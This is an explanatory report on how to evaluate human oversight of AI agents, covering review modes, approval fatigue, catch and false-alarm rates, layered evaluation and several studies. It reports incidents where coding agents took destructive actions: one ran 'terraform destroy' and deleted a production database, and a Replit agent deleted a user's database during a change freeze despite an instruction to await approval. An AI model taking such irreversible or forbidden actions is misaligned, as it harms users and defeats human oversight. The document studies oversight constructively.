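# Evaluating human oversight of AI agents with human participants

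## What human oversight of an AI agent consists of

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or operating a browser. Agents make mistakes, and some of their actions are hard to undo, so developers and regulators commonly rely on a person, the reviewer, to notice and correct those mistakes. The reviewer is often the user who gave the agent its task. Researchers can evaluate this safeguard by having people supervise an agent and recording which mistakes they stop. The result depends on the reviewer, the agent, the interface, any automated checks and the organisation around them, which together make up the oversight system.

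### One mistake, step by step

On the evening of 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was supervising Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while it moved a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. As Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), the agent was using Terraform, a program that builds and deletes servers and databases from a written description. Terraform records what it has built in a state file, which Grigorev had left on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started to build everything again. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources on the screen, realised that it made no sense, questioned the agent and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

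Grigorev told the agent to delete the duplicates and meanwhile fetched the state file from the old computer. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live database of a course platform, with two and a half years of students' homework and projects. Grigorev did not notice the swap. The agent then printed that it would run "terraform destroy", which deletes whatever the state file lists, because this would be cleaner than removing the duplicates one by one. That looked logical to him, and he let it run. The command deleted the database and its automatic backups. AWS staff found a surviving copy and restored it 24 hours later.

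*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which a human reviewer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do and intervenes. In this account, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information reaches the reviewer, who must then detect it and interpret it correctly. For an intervention to succeed, the reviewer must be able to act and have a helpful action available.

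Grigorev's first catch passed all of these tests, though a little late. His second attempt failed at detection. He read the message about the destroy command, had full authority over the agent and could have stopped it, but he had missed the swapped file and so misread what the command would delete. A failure at any one step lets the mistake through, so if each of five steps succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, the reviewer would stop only about 59% of the agent's mistakes.

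The reviewer had also created some of the risk himself. The agent had earlier advised him to keep the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

### What makes oversight effective

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, a colleague who happens to spot an error is not exercising it. An organisation has to assign the role and train someone to fill it.

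One way to measure the effectiveness of oversight is by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. By this standard, a reviewer who approves every action without scrutiny meets the formal requirement of a human in the loop but contributes nothing unless some harm becomes rarer or milder as a result. A reviewer who overrides correct actions can make things worse.

The same framework distinguishes three levels of ambition. At the lowest, handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. At the next, error detection, the person recognises inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. At the highest, synergy, the person relies on the system when it is right and corrects it when it is wrong, well enough that the two together do better than either would alone. Researchers also call this result complementarity. A reviewer can stop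 many dangerous commands and still not reach synergy, by rejecting so much good work that the pair achieves less than the agent would have unsupervised.

According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), whether a person can do any of this depends on four conditions. The first is causal power, meaning that the reviewer must be able to change what the system does, or at least its effects. A reviewer whose stop button does not work lacks this power, to use the paper's example. A less obvious example involves a coding agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a user's database during a declared freeze on changes, despite an explicit instruction not to proceed without human approval. The user had the right to approve or refuse, but nothing in the system enforced it.

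Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know which action would reduce it. The reviewer does not need perfect knowledge, but Grigorev lacked the one fact that mattered. Self-control means that the reviewer can decide what to do and then do it. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, in a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Severe lack of sleep has the same effect. The remaining condition, fitting intentions, means that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system may have all the power, knowledge and self-control the job needs, but lacks fitting intentions if they override the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

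On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An organisation that withholds one of them and then blames the reviewer for an accident is therefore blaming the wrong party. The conditions may also affect one another. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than those with one. These findings concern perceptions rather than performance, but a reviewer who feels like a bystander has little reason to keep monitoring the agent.

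Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree and do not specify how effective it must be in a given setting. Their conditions are useful for diagnosing why a reviewer failed, but not for predicting how often future reviewers will fail.

### Three forms of review

A reviewer can examine an agent's work before each action, during the run or after it.

When a reviewer approves each action, the agent stops and shows a permission prompt asking them to allow or deny one step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as the product's default for running commands and modifying files. It offers the best chance of preventing irreversible damage, because nothing happens until the person agrees. But reviewers must answer many prompts, and over time they develop what Anthropic calls approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they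 approve. In August 2026, the company reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of these prompts. On most of its plans, it now starts users in a mode where an automated check allows or blocks actions in the reviewer's place.

Watching live means following the trace, the record of the agent's steps, and interrupting when something looks wrong. Grigorev was doing this. It leaves the agent free to work, but the reviewer has to keep up and gets no signal about which lines deserve attention. It is unclear how many people really watch. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 57% of the 203 developers surveyed reported watching output and intervening when needed. But the 17 people interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) rarely did more than glance.

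A reviewer checking finished work reads the code or document the agent produced, or runs tests on it. The reviewer has time to think and often has a clear standard to check against. But developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that people only superficially understand code they did not write, and that they have to reread all of it after each correction because the agent may have changed other parts too. Some damage also doesn't appear in the finished work. For example, an agent can delete data with a command, or expose a password by reading a file, without changing the final code.

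People who are careful in one form of review may not be careful in another. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for less careful code reviewers was 67%, a difference too small for the survey to distinguish from chance. These habits are self-reported, but the findings are reason enough not to treat a good result for code review as evidence about permission prompts.

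Dhanorkar and colleagues also found that developers did oversight work before the agent started. The developers set limits on what it could delete, agreed on a plan with it, and split the task into small pieces. These steps are not review in the sense used here, but they determine how much there will be to review and how easy it will be to understand.

### Why the workplace is part of what is tested

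Researchers call oversight "sociotechnical" because its success depends on people and organisations as well as on software. Halving the time each reviewer has may change the number of mistakes that get through, even if the agent and interface stay the same. Any measured result therefore applies to the whole combination of agent, interface and staffing that was tested.

Workload is the clearest limit on human oversight. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people with expertise in computer science or psychology to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Software teams have a similar problem. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites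 a developer whose weekly output rose from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. Nobody reads 20,000 lines of code a week carefully, even if company policy requires human review.

Incentives influence how reviewers use the time they have. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes companies pressing engineers to produce more code with AI tools, and quotes an Amazon engineer saying that people "stop reviewing the code altogether". If a manager judges a reviewer by the number of finished features, every action she blocks counts against her. Sterz and colleagues point out that accountability can strengthen or weaken oversight. People who expect to justify their decisions may pay closer attention, but if they must file a report each time they override the system, they may let a doubtful output pass.

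Training also affects how people review, especially training that exposes them to the system's errors before they encounter them on the job. A study that gives rested, well-briefed volunteers one agent and plenty of time may be testing a different oversight system from the one the company plans to run.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The worry that automation undermines the people who supervise it is much older than AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. She argued that designers regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers could not automate. Those tasks are mostly monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

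People are badly suited to the first of these jobs. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace the human watcher, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. The same problem arises with an automated check on an agent's actions.

Taking over is harder still, because automation deprives operators of practice. Manual skills fade without use, and people retain working knowledge of a process only by applying it and seeing the results. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing; those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to find out. Someone who steps in during an emergency may lack both the skill and this knowledge, just when an unusual fault demands more ability than average. Bainbridge suspected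 that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. The most reliable systems, where people rarely intervene, might therefore need the most spending on training.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" argues that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" when a machine is installed because it makes better decisions than people do. The monitor cannot check those decisions in real time and can only judge, at some more general level, whether they seem acceptable.

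*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument directly to agents, arguing that extended use of AI reduces the attention and expertise needed to supervise it. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence on lost skill comes from other uses of AI. The analogy with Bainbridge's operator is also imperfect, because the operator watched dials that barely moved, while the reviewer of a coding agent has far too much to read. An agent can also usually be paused with little disruption, unlike an aircraft in flight, so its reviewer has time that a pilot lacks. The analogy still holds in that serious faults are rare and a person who has stopped writing code gets less practice at judging it.

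### Measuring what a reviewer catches

In ordinary work, nobody knows how many mistakes a reviewer has missed. Grigorev caught one mistake and found out about another because a website went down, but he may have missed others that evening that did no visible damage. Researchers therefore insert known mistakes or dangerous actions, called planted faults, into the agent's work to see whether the reviewer notices them.

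The catch rate is the share of faults that the reviewer stops or corrects. It means little alone, because a reviewer who rejects every action will catch every fault. Researchers therefore also need the false-alarm rate, the share of correct or harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Anthropic's 97% approval figure shows why both are necessary. Most of those prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, which a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve. Unless researchers know whether users approved the dangerous requests, the figure is about equally consistent with careful and careless users.

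One common explanation for a low catch rate is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Researchers use the more neutral word deference for adopting the agent's choice, whether or not that choice is wrong. Deference is not by itself a sign of automation bias, and with a reliable agent it is usually the right policy. Sterz and colleagues note that diverting attention from a system that works well is rational. It becomes a problem when people conclude from a long run without mishap that checking is pointless.

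Planting faults also changes the behavior being measured. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to keep operators alert by artificially raising the computer's failure rate, because they would stop trusting the system. She cited a study in which people performed worse with computer assistance, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Prevalence, the share of reviewed items that contain a fault, can therefore affect an experiment's results. If a fifth of the actions in an experiment are dangerous, participants will soon learn to be suspicious, and their catch rate may poorly predict how often someone who sees one dangerous action a month would catch it.

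## Why most safety evaluations test the model alone

Few safety evaluations report a catch rate, because few include a reviewer. Before releasing a model or agent, developers mostly rely on isolated evaluations, which have no human participants.

### How rare tests with people are

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) is the most thorough count. The researchers collected more than 200 safety evaluations published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023 and sorted them by whether they examined a model's outputs, people's interactions with the system or its effects on society. Most examined only outputs. The researchers had searched for human-computer interaction studies by name and counted them as evaluations, so a narrow definition of evaluation does not explain the shortage of interaction studies.

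That count ends before coding agents came into wide use, and the evidence since then is less systematic. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that most agent benchmarks measure whether an agent working alone produces the required output, not how well it supports human oversight. Their non-exhaustive list of examples includes ten benchmarks of this kind and four that include simulated users, only one of which also includes real users.

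Studies with people are uncommon in AI research generally. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that about 9% of papers at two leading AI conferences from 2021 to 2023 involved human data. Involving human data is a broad category, so the share of papers in which a person supervised an AI system was presumably much smaller.

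### Why researchers leave people out

Time is probably the biggest obstacle. Data collection for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) took almost eight weeks in 2024. *Nature Medicine* published the study in February 2026, 16 months after the last participant finished, and by then all three models it tested had newer successors. A company testing its own product doesn't have to wait for a journal, but even eight weeks is long when developers release new models every few weeks.

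Money is less of an obstacle for studies of the general public. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for the final sample of 1,298 people. Professional reviewers cost far more. Sixty engineers working for two hours at $100 an hour would cost $12,000, not including the cost of building the test environment. Professionals are also hard to recruit. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that confidentiality agreements and competition made developers at other firms reluctant to talk, and 12 of their 17 interviewees came from the researchers' own company.

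Results from human studies are also harder to repeat. A developer can run the same automated test on two models and attribute most of the difference to the models. In a human study, differences between reviewers affect the results. Reviewers who have caught a planted fault will remember it, so each new version of an agent needs new participants or new faults. Automated tests have shared software and protocols, but Ibrahim and colleagues find that researchers running human studies lack comparable infrastructure, and that current platforms mainly support single sessions.

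Studies with people usually require ethics approval and informed consent. These requirements seriously limit some research, since researchers cannot simply expose vulnerable people to a chatbot that may harm them. They should limit oversight studies less, because a reviewer who lets an agent delete a fake database has lost nothing. Researchers may still have to hide the planted faults from participants and explain them afterwards.

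Rauh and colleagues attribute the gap partly to AI practitioners' preference for automated benchmarks, which they know well, over the methods of human-computer interaction and the social sciences. Developers under deadline also tend to reuse existing benchmarks. For example, Rauh and colleagues trace one bias test from a 2019 paper through the evaluations of the language models GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM 2. Researchers who do study people have not filled the gap either. According to Dhanorkar and colleagues, most work on oversight is conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks.

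Finally, developers can leave oversight to the product's users. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that governance frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, require human oversight and assume it is feasible, but do not examine what it looks like in practice. Users then often have to do the work. A company that sells access to a model has a fair excuse for this, because it does not know who will review the output or through what interface. The excuse is much weaker for a company such as Anthropic, which supplies both its coding agent and the permission prompts.

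### What isolated evaluation does well

Even an evaluator with unlimited time and money would want to test the agent alone first, because that shows what the reviewer will have to deal with. Suppose that an agent attempts a dangerous action in a share *p* of its runs, and that the reviewer's catch rate is *c*. The share of runs in which a dangerous action gets through is then

*p* × (1 − *c*).

If the agent attempts such an action once in 1,000 runs and the reviewer catches 70% of attempts, the action goes through in three of every 10,000 runs. Cutting the attempt rate to a tenth would reduce this to 0.3 in 10,000, while raising the catch rate to 95% would reduce it only to 0.5. The first figure assumes that the catch rate stays the same as dangerous actions become rarer, which it may not. Testing the agent alone can estimate the attempt rate, *p*, but not the catch rate, *c*.

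Automated tests can also search for failures on a scale that a panel of engineers cannot match. To show with 95% confidence that an agent misbehaves less than once in 10,000 runs, a developer needs about 30,000 runs without any misbehaviour. Rauh and colleagues add that language models can write inputs designed to provoke harmful behaviour, which is faster than asking people to invent them and spares human raters from disturbing material. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who want more studies of oversight, still regard benchmarks as useful for comparing agents in an organised way.

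Testing the model alone can also be defended as cautious. If the reviewer can only block actions, adding one cannot make the agent more dangerous, so testing without one gives a worst-case estimate. But reviewers also give instructions, supply information and overrule good advice, as Grigorev did, so a test in which the agent receives clear instructions and nobody interferes may be too optimistic.

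How much this matters depends on the claim a developer wants to support. Testing the model alone could in principle show that an agent is safe enough to run unsupervised. But if the developer argues that a person will catch the agent's remaining mistakes, these tests don't measure whether the person does.

### A model that did well alone

Bean and colleagues tested how well a model's score predicts what people achieve with it. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios. Some consulted one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

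When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than the control group. The models alone chose the right response in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description. Many users also failed to pick out the right suggestion when they did receive it. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. In the users' final lists, 38.7% were correct, so users chose among the suggestions hardly better than at random.

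This failure to pick out the right suggestion is the most relevant to oversight, because an agent's trace may also contain everything needed to spot a mistake and still not help the person reading it.

Medical exam questions did not predict the problem. The researchers scored the models on 236 of them about the same conditions, and those scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

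The participants had no medical training and were asking models released in 2024 about imaginary symptoms. Engineers who check code for a living may do much better, and a newer model may ask for the missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users will do better too. We can therefore infer little about coding agents from these percentages. But the study does show that a model can score near 95% while the people using it score below 35%, and a developer who has only the model's score cannot tell the size of the gap. Other studies also give reason to expect a shortfall. In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments cited by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone.

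### Proposals for layered evaluation

Several groups have proposed keeping tests of the model alone and adding others. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes three layers of evaluation. Capability evaluation examines the system and its parts, human-interaction evaluation examines what happens when people use it, and systemic evaluation examines its effects on institutions, the economy and the environment. For a coding agent, researchers might first measure how often it tries to delete live data, then test whether reviewers stop it. Once many firms depend on the agent, researchers would test whether the firms' engineers are losing the skill to check its work.

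The idea comes from safety engineering. Engineers in hazardous industries used to list the ways each component could fail and treat the sum of those assessments as an assessment of the whole system. This worked for constrained processes, but Weidinger and colleagues argue that it fails where people and software interact freely. They call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient". *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) similarly concludes from transport, aerospace and drug development that safety metrics have to apply to real-world performance.

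Ibrahim and colleagues are mainly concerned with harms to users, such as manipulation and overreliance, but one of their suggestions would also reduce the cost of studying oversight. Researchers could first run experiments with people to establish which model behaviours lead to harm, and then test for those behaviours automatically. If an experiment showed that reviewers miss destructive commands when the agent's summary leaves them out, developers could count such omissions in every new version without recruiting participants. They would have to repeat the human experiment from time to time, because a new interface could change what reviewers notice.

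The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has gone furthest in trying out layered evaluation, through a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). According to NIST, five organisations took part in the pilot. The pilot report (NIST, 2025) covers three kinds of chatbot task: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals and planning trips. In model testing, the evaluators gave each application a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for the task as they might in ordinary life.

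Annotators labelled 508 of the resulting conversations, and NIST combined their labels with the testers' questionnaire answers into risk scores from 0 to 10. It published three examples, in which a higher score means more risk:

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

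NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, since each had a different task. Compared with their own results on fixed prompts, though, applications A and B looked riskier in ordinary use, and application C looked safer. The scoring could explain part of the difference, because the field-test scores include questions that the model tests did not. But averaging only the five questions common to both gives the same pattern. The score rises from 0.7 to 2.1 for A and from 2.3 to 2.9 for B, and falls from 6.3 to 2.8 for C.

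The prompts probably explain some of this. There were only eight for meal planning, including a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", which few people planning a barbecue would make, and three for television. A larger set of more typical prompts might have produced results closer to those in the field, so the pilot is weak evidence that isolated tests must mislead. It also provides little evidence about oversight of agents, because the field testers were asking chatbots for information rather than supervising a system that could act.

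ARIA is still voluntary. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that it is not a certification programme, and that later versions will let agencies and industries adapt the scores to their own tolerance for risk. In September 2026, NIST issued a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. It has also expanded its testing of models. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service, announced in July 2026, that uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas.

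### Letting a model play the reviewer

If people are slow and expensive, a developer might use a second model as the reviewer. Ibrahim and colleagues think simulated users can be useful where a study could harm real ones, but caution that simulations can misrepresent people, especially members of marginalised groups. Rauh and colleagues warn that when one model evaluates another built on the same base, the two may share blind spots.

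Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with a model playing the patient, in 300 simulated conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants did. They also struggled with different scenarios than the humans did. Across scenarios, simulated and human scores had no relationship for naming conditions and only a weak one for choosing a response. The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or none did.

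*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an experiment by an independent researcher, comes closer to the reviewer's job. In it, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs written by a smaller model. Each brief contained nine figures, and some contained one planted fault. The reviewing model could look up lines of the companies' accounts. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as 10 hours (600 minutes). Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeded 27/600, or 4.5%.

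The model followed this arithmetic closely. When Lijo told it truthfully that 2% of briefs contained an error, it checked nothing in three reviews out of four. At 5% it checked every figure in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above it always did. It hardly ever checked only some of the figures, although a single lookup caught about a third of the planted faults. At an error rate of 5%, one lookup would have reduced the expected time lost from 30 minutes to about 23, which is also less than with a full check.

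Lijo then told the reviewer, a model, that 3% of briefs contained an error, when 30% did. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. No wrong figures reached the client when the reviewer knew the true rate. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

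This looks like automation bias, but Lijo says the experiment shows nothing directly about people, and the details support him. The reviewing model was told exactly how much its time and a mistake would count against it, which no engineer facing a permission prompt is told. Each review took place in a separate session, so neither fatigue nor complacency from a long run of clean briefs could build up. Across the three groups in the test of misplaced trust, the model corrected the error all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed it, whereas Bean's participants often had the right answer in front of them and did not use it. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed mostly glanced at what they were reviewing, while the model checked everything or nothing.

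Lijo's experiment with a simulated reviewer is still direct evidence about the automated checks that many companies already run with models, though it tested only one model. Its 540 sessions cost $9.27 at list prices, so researchers could also pilot a study with simulations before paying people to take part. The simulated reviewer caught 89% of the faults in which a figure came from the wrong company, which left a duplicate number in the brief, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. A researcher who saw that in a pilot might replace the easy fault before recruiting anyone.

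## How to measure what a reviewer adds

Whenever a reviewer approves or rejects an agent's action, one of four things happens:

| | The action contains a fault | The action is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects it | Catch | False alarm |
| Reviewer approves it | Miss | Correct approval |

In the formulas below, *H* (for "hit") is the catch rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate. Suppose Maya rejects 60% of faulty actions and 5% of harmless ones, while Tom rejects 84% and 16%. Tom catches more faults, but he also rejects harmless actions about three times as often.

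Accuracy does not show which of them is the better reviewer, because it depends on how common faults are. If half the actions contain a fault, Tom judges 84% of them correctly and Maya 77.5%. If only one action in 100 contains a fault, Tom still scores 84%, but Maya scores about 95%, and a colleague who approves everything without looking scores 99%.

### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory describes the difference between Maya and Tom with two numbers. It assumes that every action arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty actions arouse more on average, but some harmless actions look worse than some faulty ones. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve for harmless actions and another bell curve, with the same width but a higher average, for faulty ones. The reviewer rejects any action that arouses more than a certain amount of suspicion.

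Discrimination, *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, a 2019 paper of that title, measures it in standard deviations, and at zero a person cannot tell the two kinds of action apart. The threshold, *c*, is the amount of suspicion at which the reviewer starts to reject, measured from the midpoint between the curves. Researchers calculate both from the two rates:

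*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

The function *z* converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the centre. So *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1, and *z*(0.16) is about −1.

For Maya, *z*(0.60) is about 0.25 and *z*(0.05) is about −1.64, which gives a *d′* of about 1.90 and a *c* of about 0.70. Tom's *d′* is about 1.99 and his *c* is 0. The two reviewers can tell faulty actions from harmless ones almost equally well, but Maya wants more evidence before she objects. If she lowered her *c* to 0, she would catch about 83% of faults and reject about 17% of harmless actions, close to Tom's rates.

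A manager could therefore get more catches from Maya by telling her to object more readily, but she would also raise more false alarms. To get more catches without more false alarms, the manager has to make faults easier to recognise. Grigorev, for example, might have stopped the destroy command if the screen had listed the live database among the things the command would delete.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using this theory to study oversight. They argue that oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, and that features of the task, the system and the person can affect both discrimination and the readiness to report an error. They count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors. To study unfairness, researchers first have to choose a standard of fairness, because otherwise they can't tell whether an objection was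 a correct detection or a false alarm. Researchers studying agents similarly have to decide beforehand whether, for example, a coding agent is at fault if it tidies up a file that nobody asked it to touch.

The distinction between discrimination and threshold matters when researchers compare interfaces. Suppose reviewers do worse after a developer adds detail to the trace. The detail may make bad work look convincing, which lowers discrimination, or it may give reviewers more to doubt, which lowers the threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) sets out these competing hypotheses for language models that oversee other models' recommendations, and points out that they have opposite implications for design. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that two systems can also produce equal performance while leading people to apply different thresholds.

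The meaning of a high *c* varies between studies, so readers have to check each study's definition. Here it means a reluctance to reject, whereas in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) it means a tendency to reject the AI's advice.

The formulas also break down when a reviewer catches every fault or raises no false alarms, because *z* is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of faults, and does the same for false alarms and harmless actions. A reviewer who caught ten faults out of ten would get a corrected catch rate of 10.5/11, or about 95%. With so few faults, the correction partly determines *d′*. The assumption of equal widths can also fail. Some planted faults are blatant and others well hidden, so suspicion may vary more for faulty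 actions than for harmless ones, and *d′* will then change somewhat when the reviewer moves the threshold. Studies should therefore always report *H* and *F* themselves.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows how to calculate the best threshold, which neither number gives, from the prevalence of faults, the reviewer's discrimination and the value of each outcome. When one action in 100 is faulty, Tom's record is better than Maya's only if a miss is more than about 45 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is plausible if the missed fault deletes a database, but not if it is a badly named variable.

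### Opportunity and risk

To measure what a reviewer adds to an AI, researchers need to know the reviewer's catch rate and whether the reviewer and the AI make different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested for different mistakes on 3,957 items in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. Some items asked whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether an agent's transcript looked suspicious or whether an AI's message was deceptive. Others were questions of fact, reasoning, bias or preference. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. Each item received three judgements from people working alone and three under each of two forms of AI assistance. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered the same items.

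Shi and colleagues define opportunity as the share of items on which the human is right and the AI wrong. Risk is the share on which the AI is right and the human wrong. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items. For people working alone, the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%, so replacing all of Sonnet's answers with theirs would give an accuracy of

65.3% + 12.7% − 15.5% = 62.5%.

The human answer here is the most common answer among three people. A single reviewer would usually do worse. On the cultural knowledge questions, for example, people working alone were right about 60% of the time and groups of three about 71%.

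Someone who always knew which of the two answers to trust would score 65.3% + 12.7%, or 78.0%. In practice, it is hard to know which to trust. Shi and colleagues tried many automatic rules for choosing between the answers, most of them based on how confident the model and the people were. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human condition, even the rule that did best on the test items scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the model or the people alone, whichever was better. A reviewer deciding whether to overrule an agent has the same problem.

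People were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet was wrong on 34.7%. If their errors had been independent, people would have corrected Sonnet on about 21.7% of items instead of 12.7%. They were still a more useful second opinion than Gemini, which was more accurate overall but corrected fewer of Sonnet's errors on seven of the eight datasets.

The household robot example illustrates opportunity and risk in a task close to oversight. On one set of tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet correctly accepted, while Sonnet refused only one that people correctly accepted. Part of people's advantage on unsafe tasks may therefore come from a lower threshold for refusing, not from being better at telling safe tasks from unsafe ones. If so, a developer could get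 some of that advantage by making the model more cautious.

For a reviewer who approves or rejects actions, opportunity and risk follow directly from the catch and false-alarm rates. If *p* is the prevalence of faults and the alternative is to let every action through, then

opportunity = *p* × *H*, and risk = (1 − *p*) × *F*.

When one action in 100 is faulty, Maya correctly stops 0.6% of all actions and wrongly rejects 4.95%. If every wrong decision counts equally, she makes things worse. She is worth having if a fault does more than about eight times as much damage as a false alarm.

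The 12.7% figure does not apply to a reliable agent, because opportunity in the formula cannot exceed the agent's error rate. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which a model scored below 70%, and they excluded two tests of hidden or unwanted model behaviour because a model scored about 96% on them. If an agent makes one mistake in 1,000 actions, its reviewer's opportunity is at most 0.1%, while the risk depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate.

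### How a steady average can hide a loss

In one form of assistance that Shi and colleagues tested, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale, and the person chose one or gave another answer. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid Sonnet's confidence to discourage people from just following its top answer. With this assistance, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items that Sonnet got wrong but rose by 7.3 percentage points on the items it got right. These changes almost cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%.

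Multiplying these rates by Sonnet's own accuracy gives the share of all items in each group:

| | Working alone | Choosing among Sonnet's candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| Only the people right (opportunity) | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Only Sonnet right (risk) | 15.5% | 10.7% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 27.6% |
| People's overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% |

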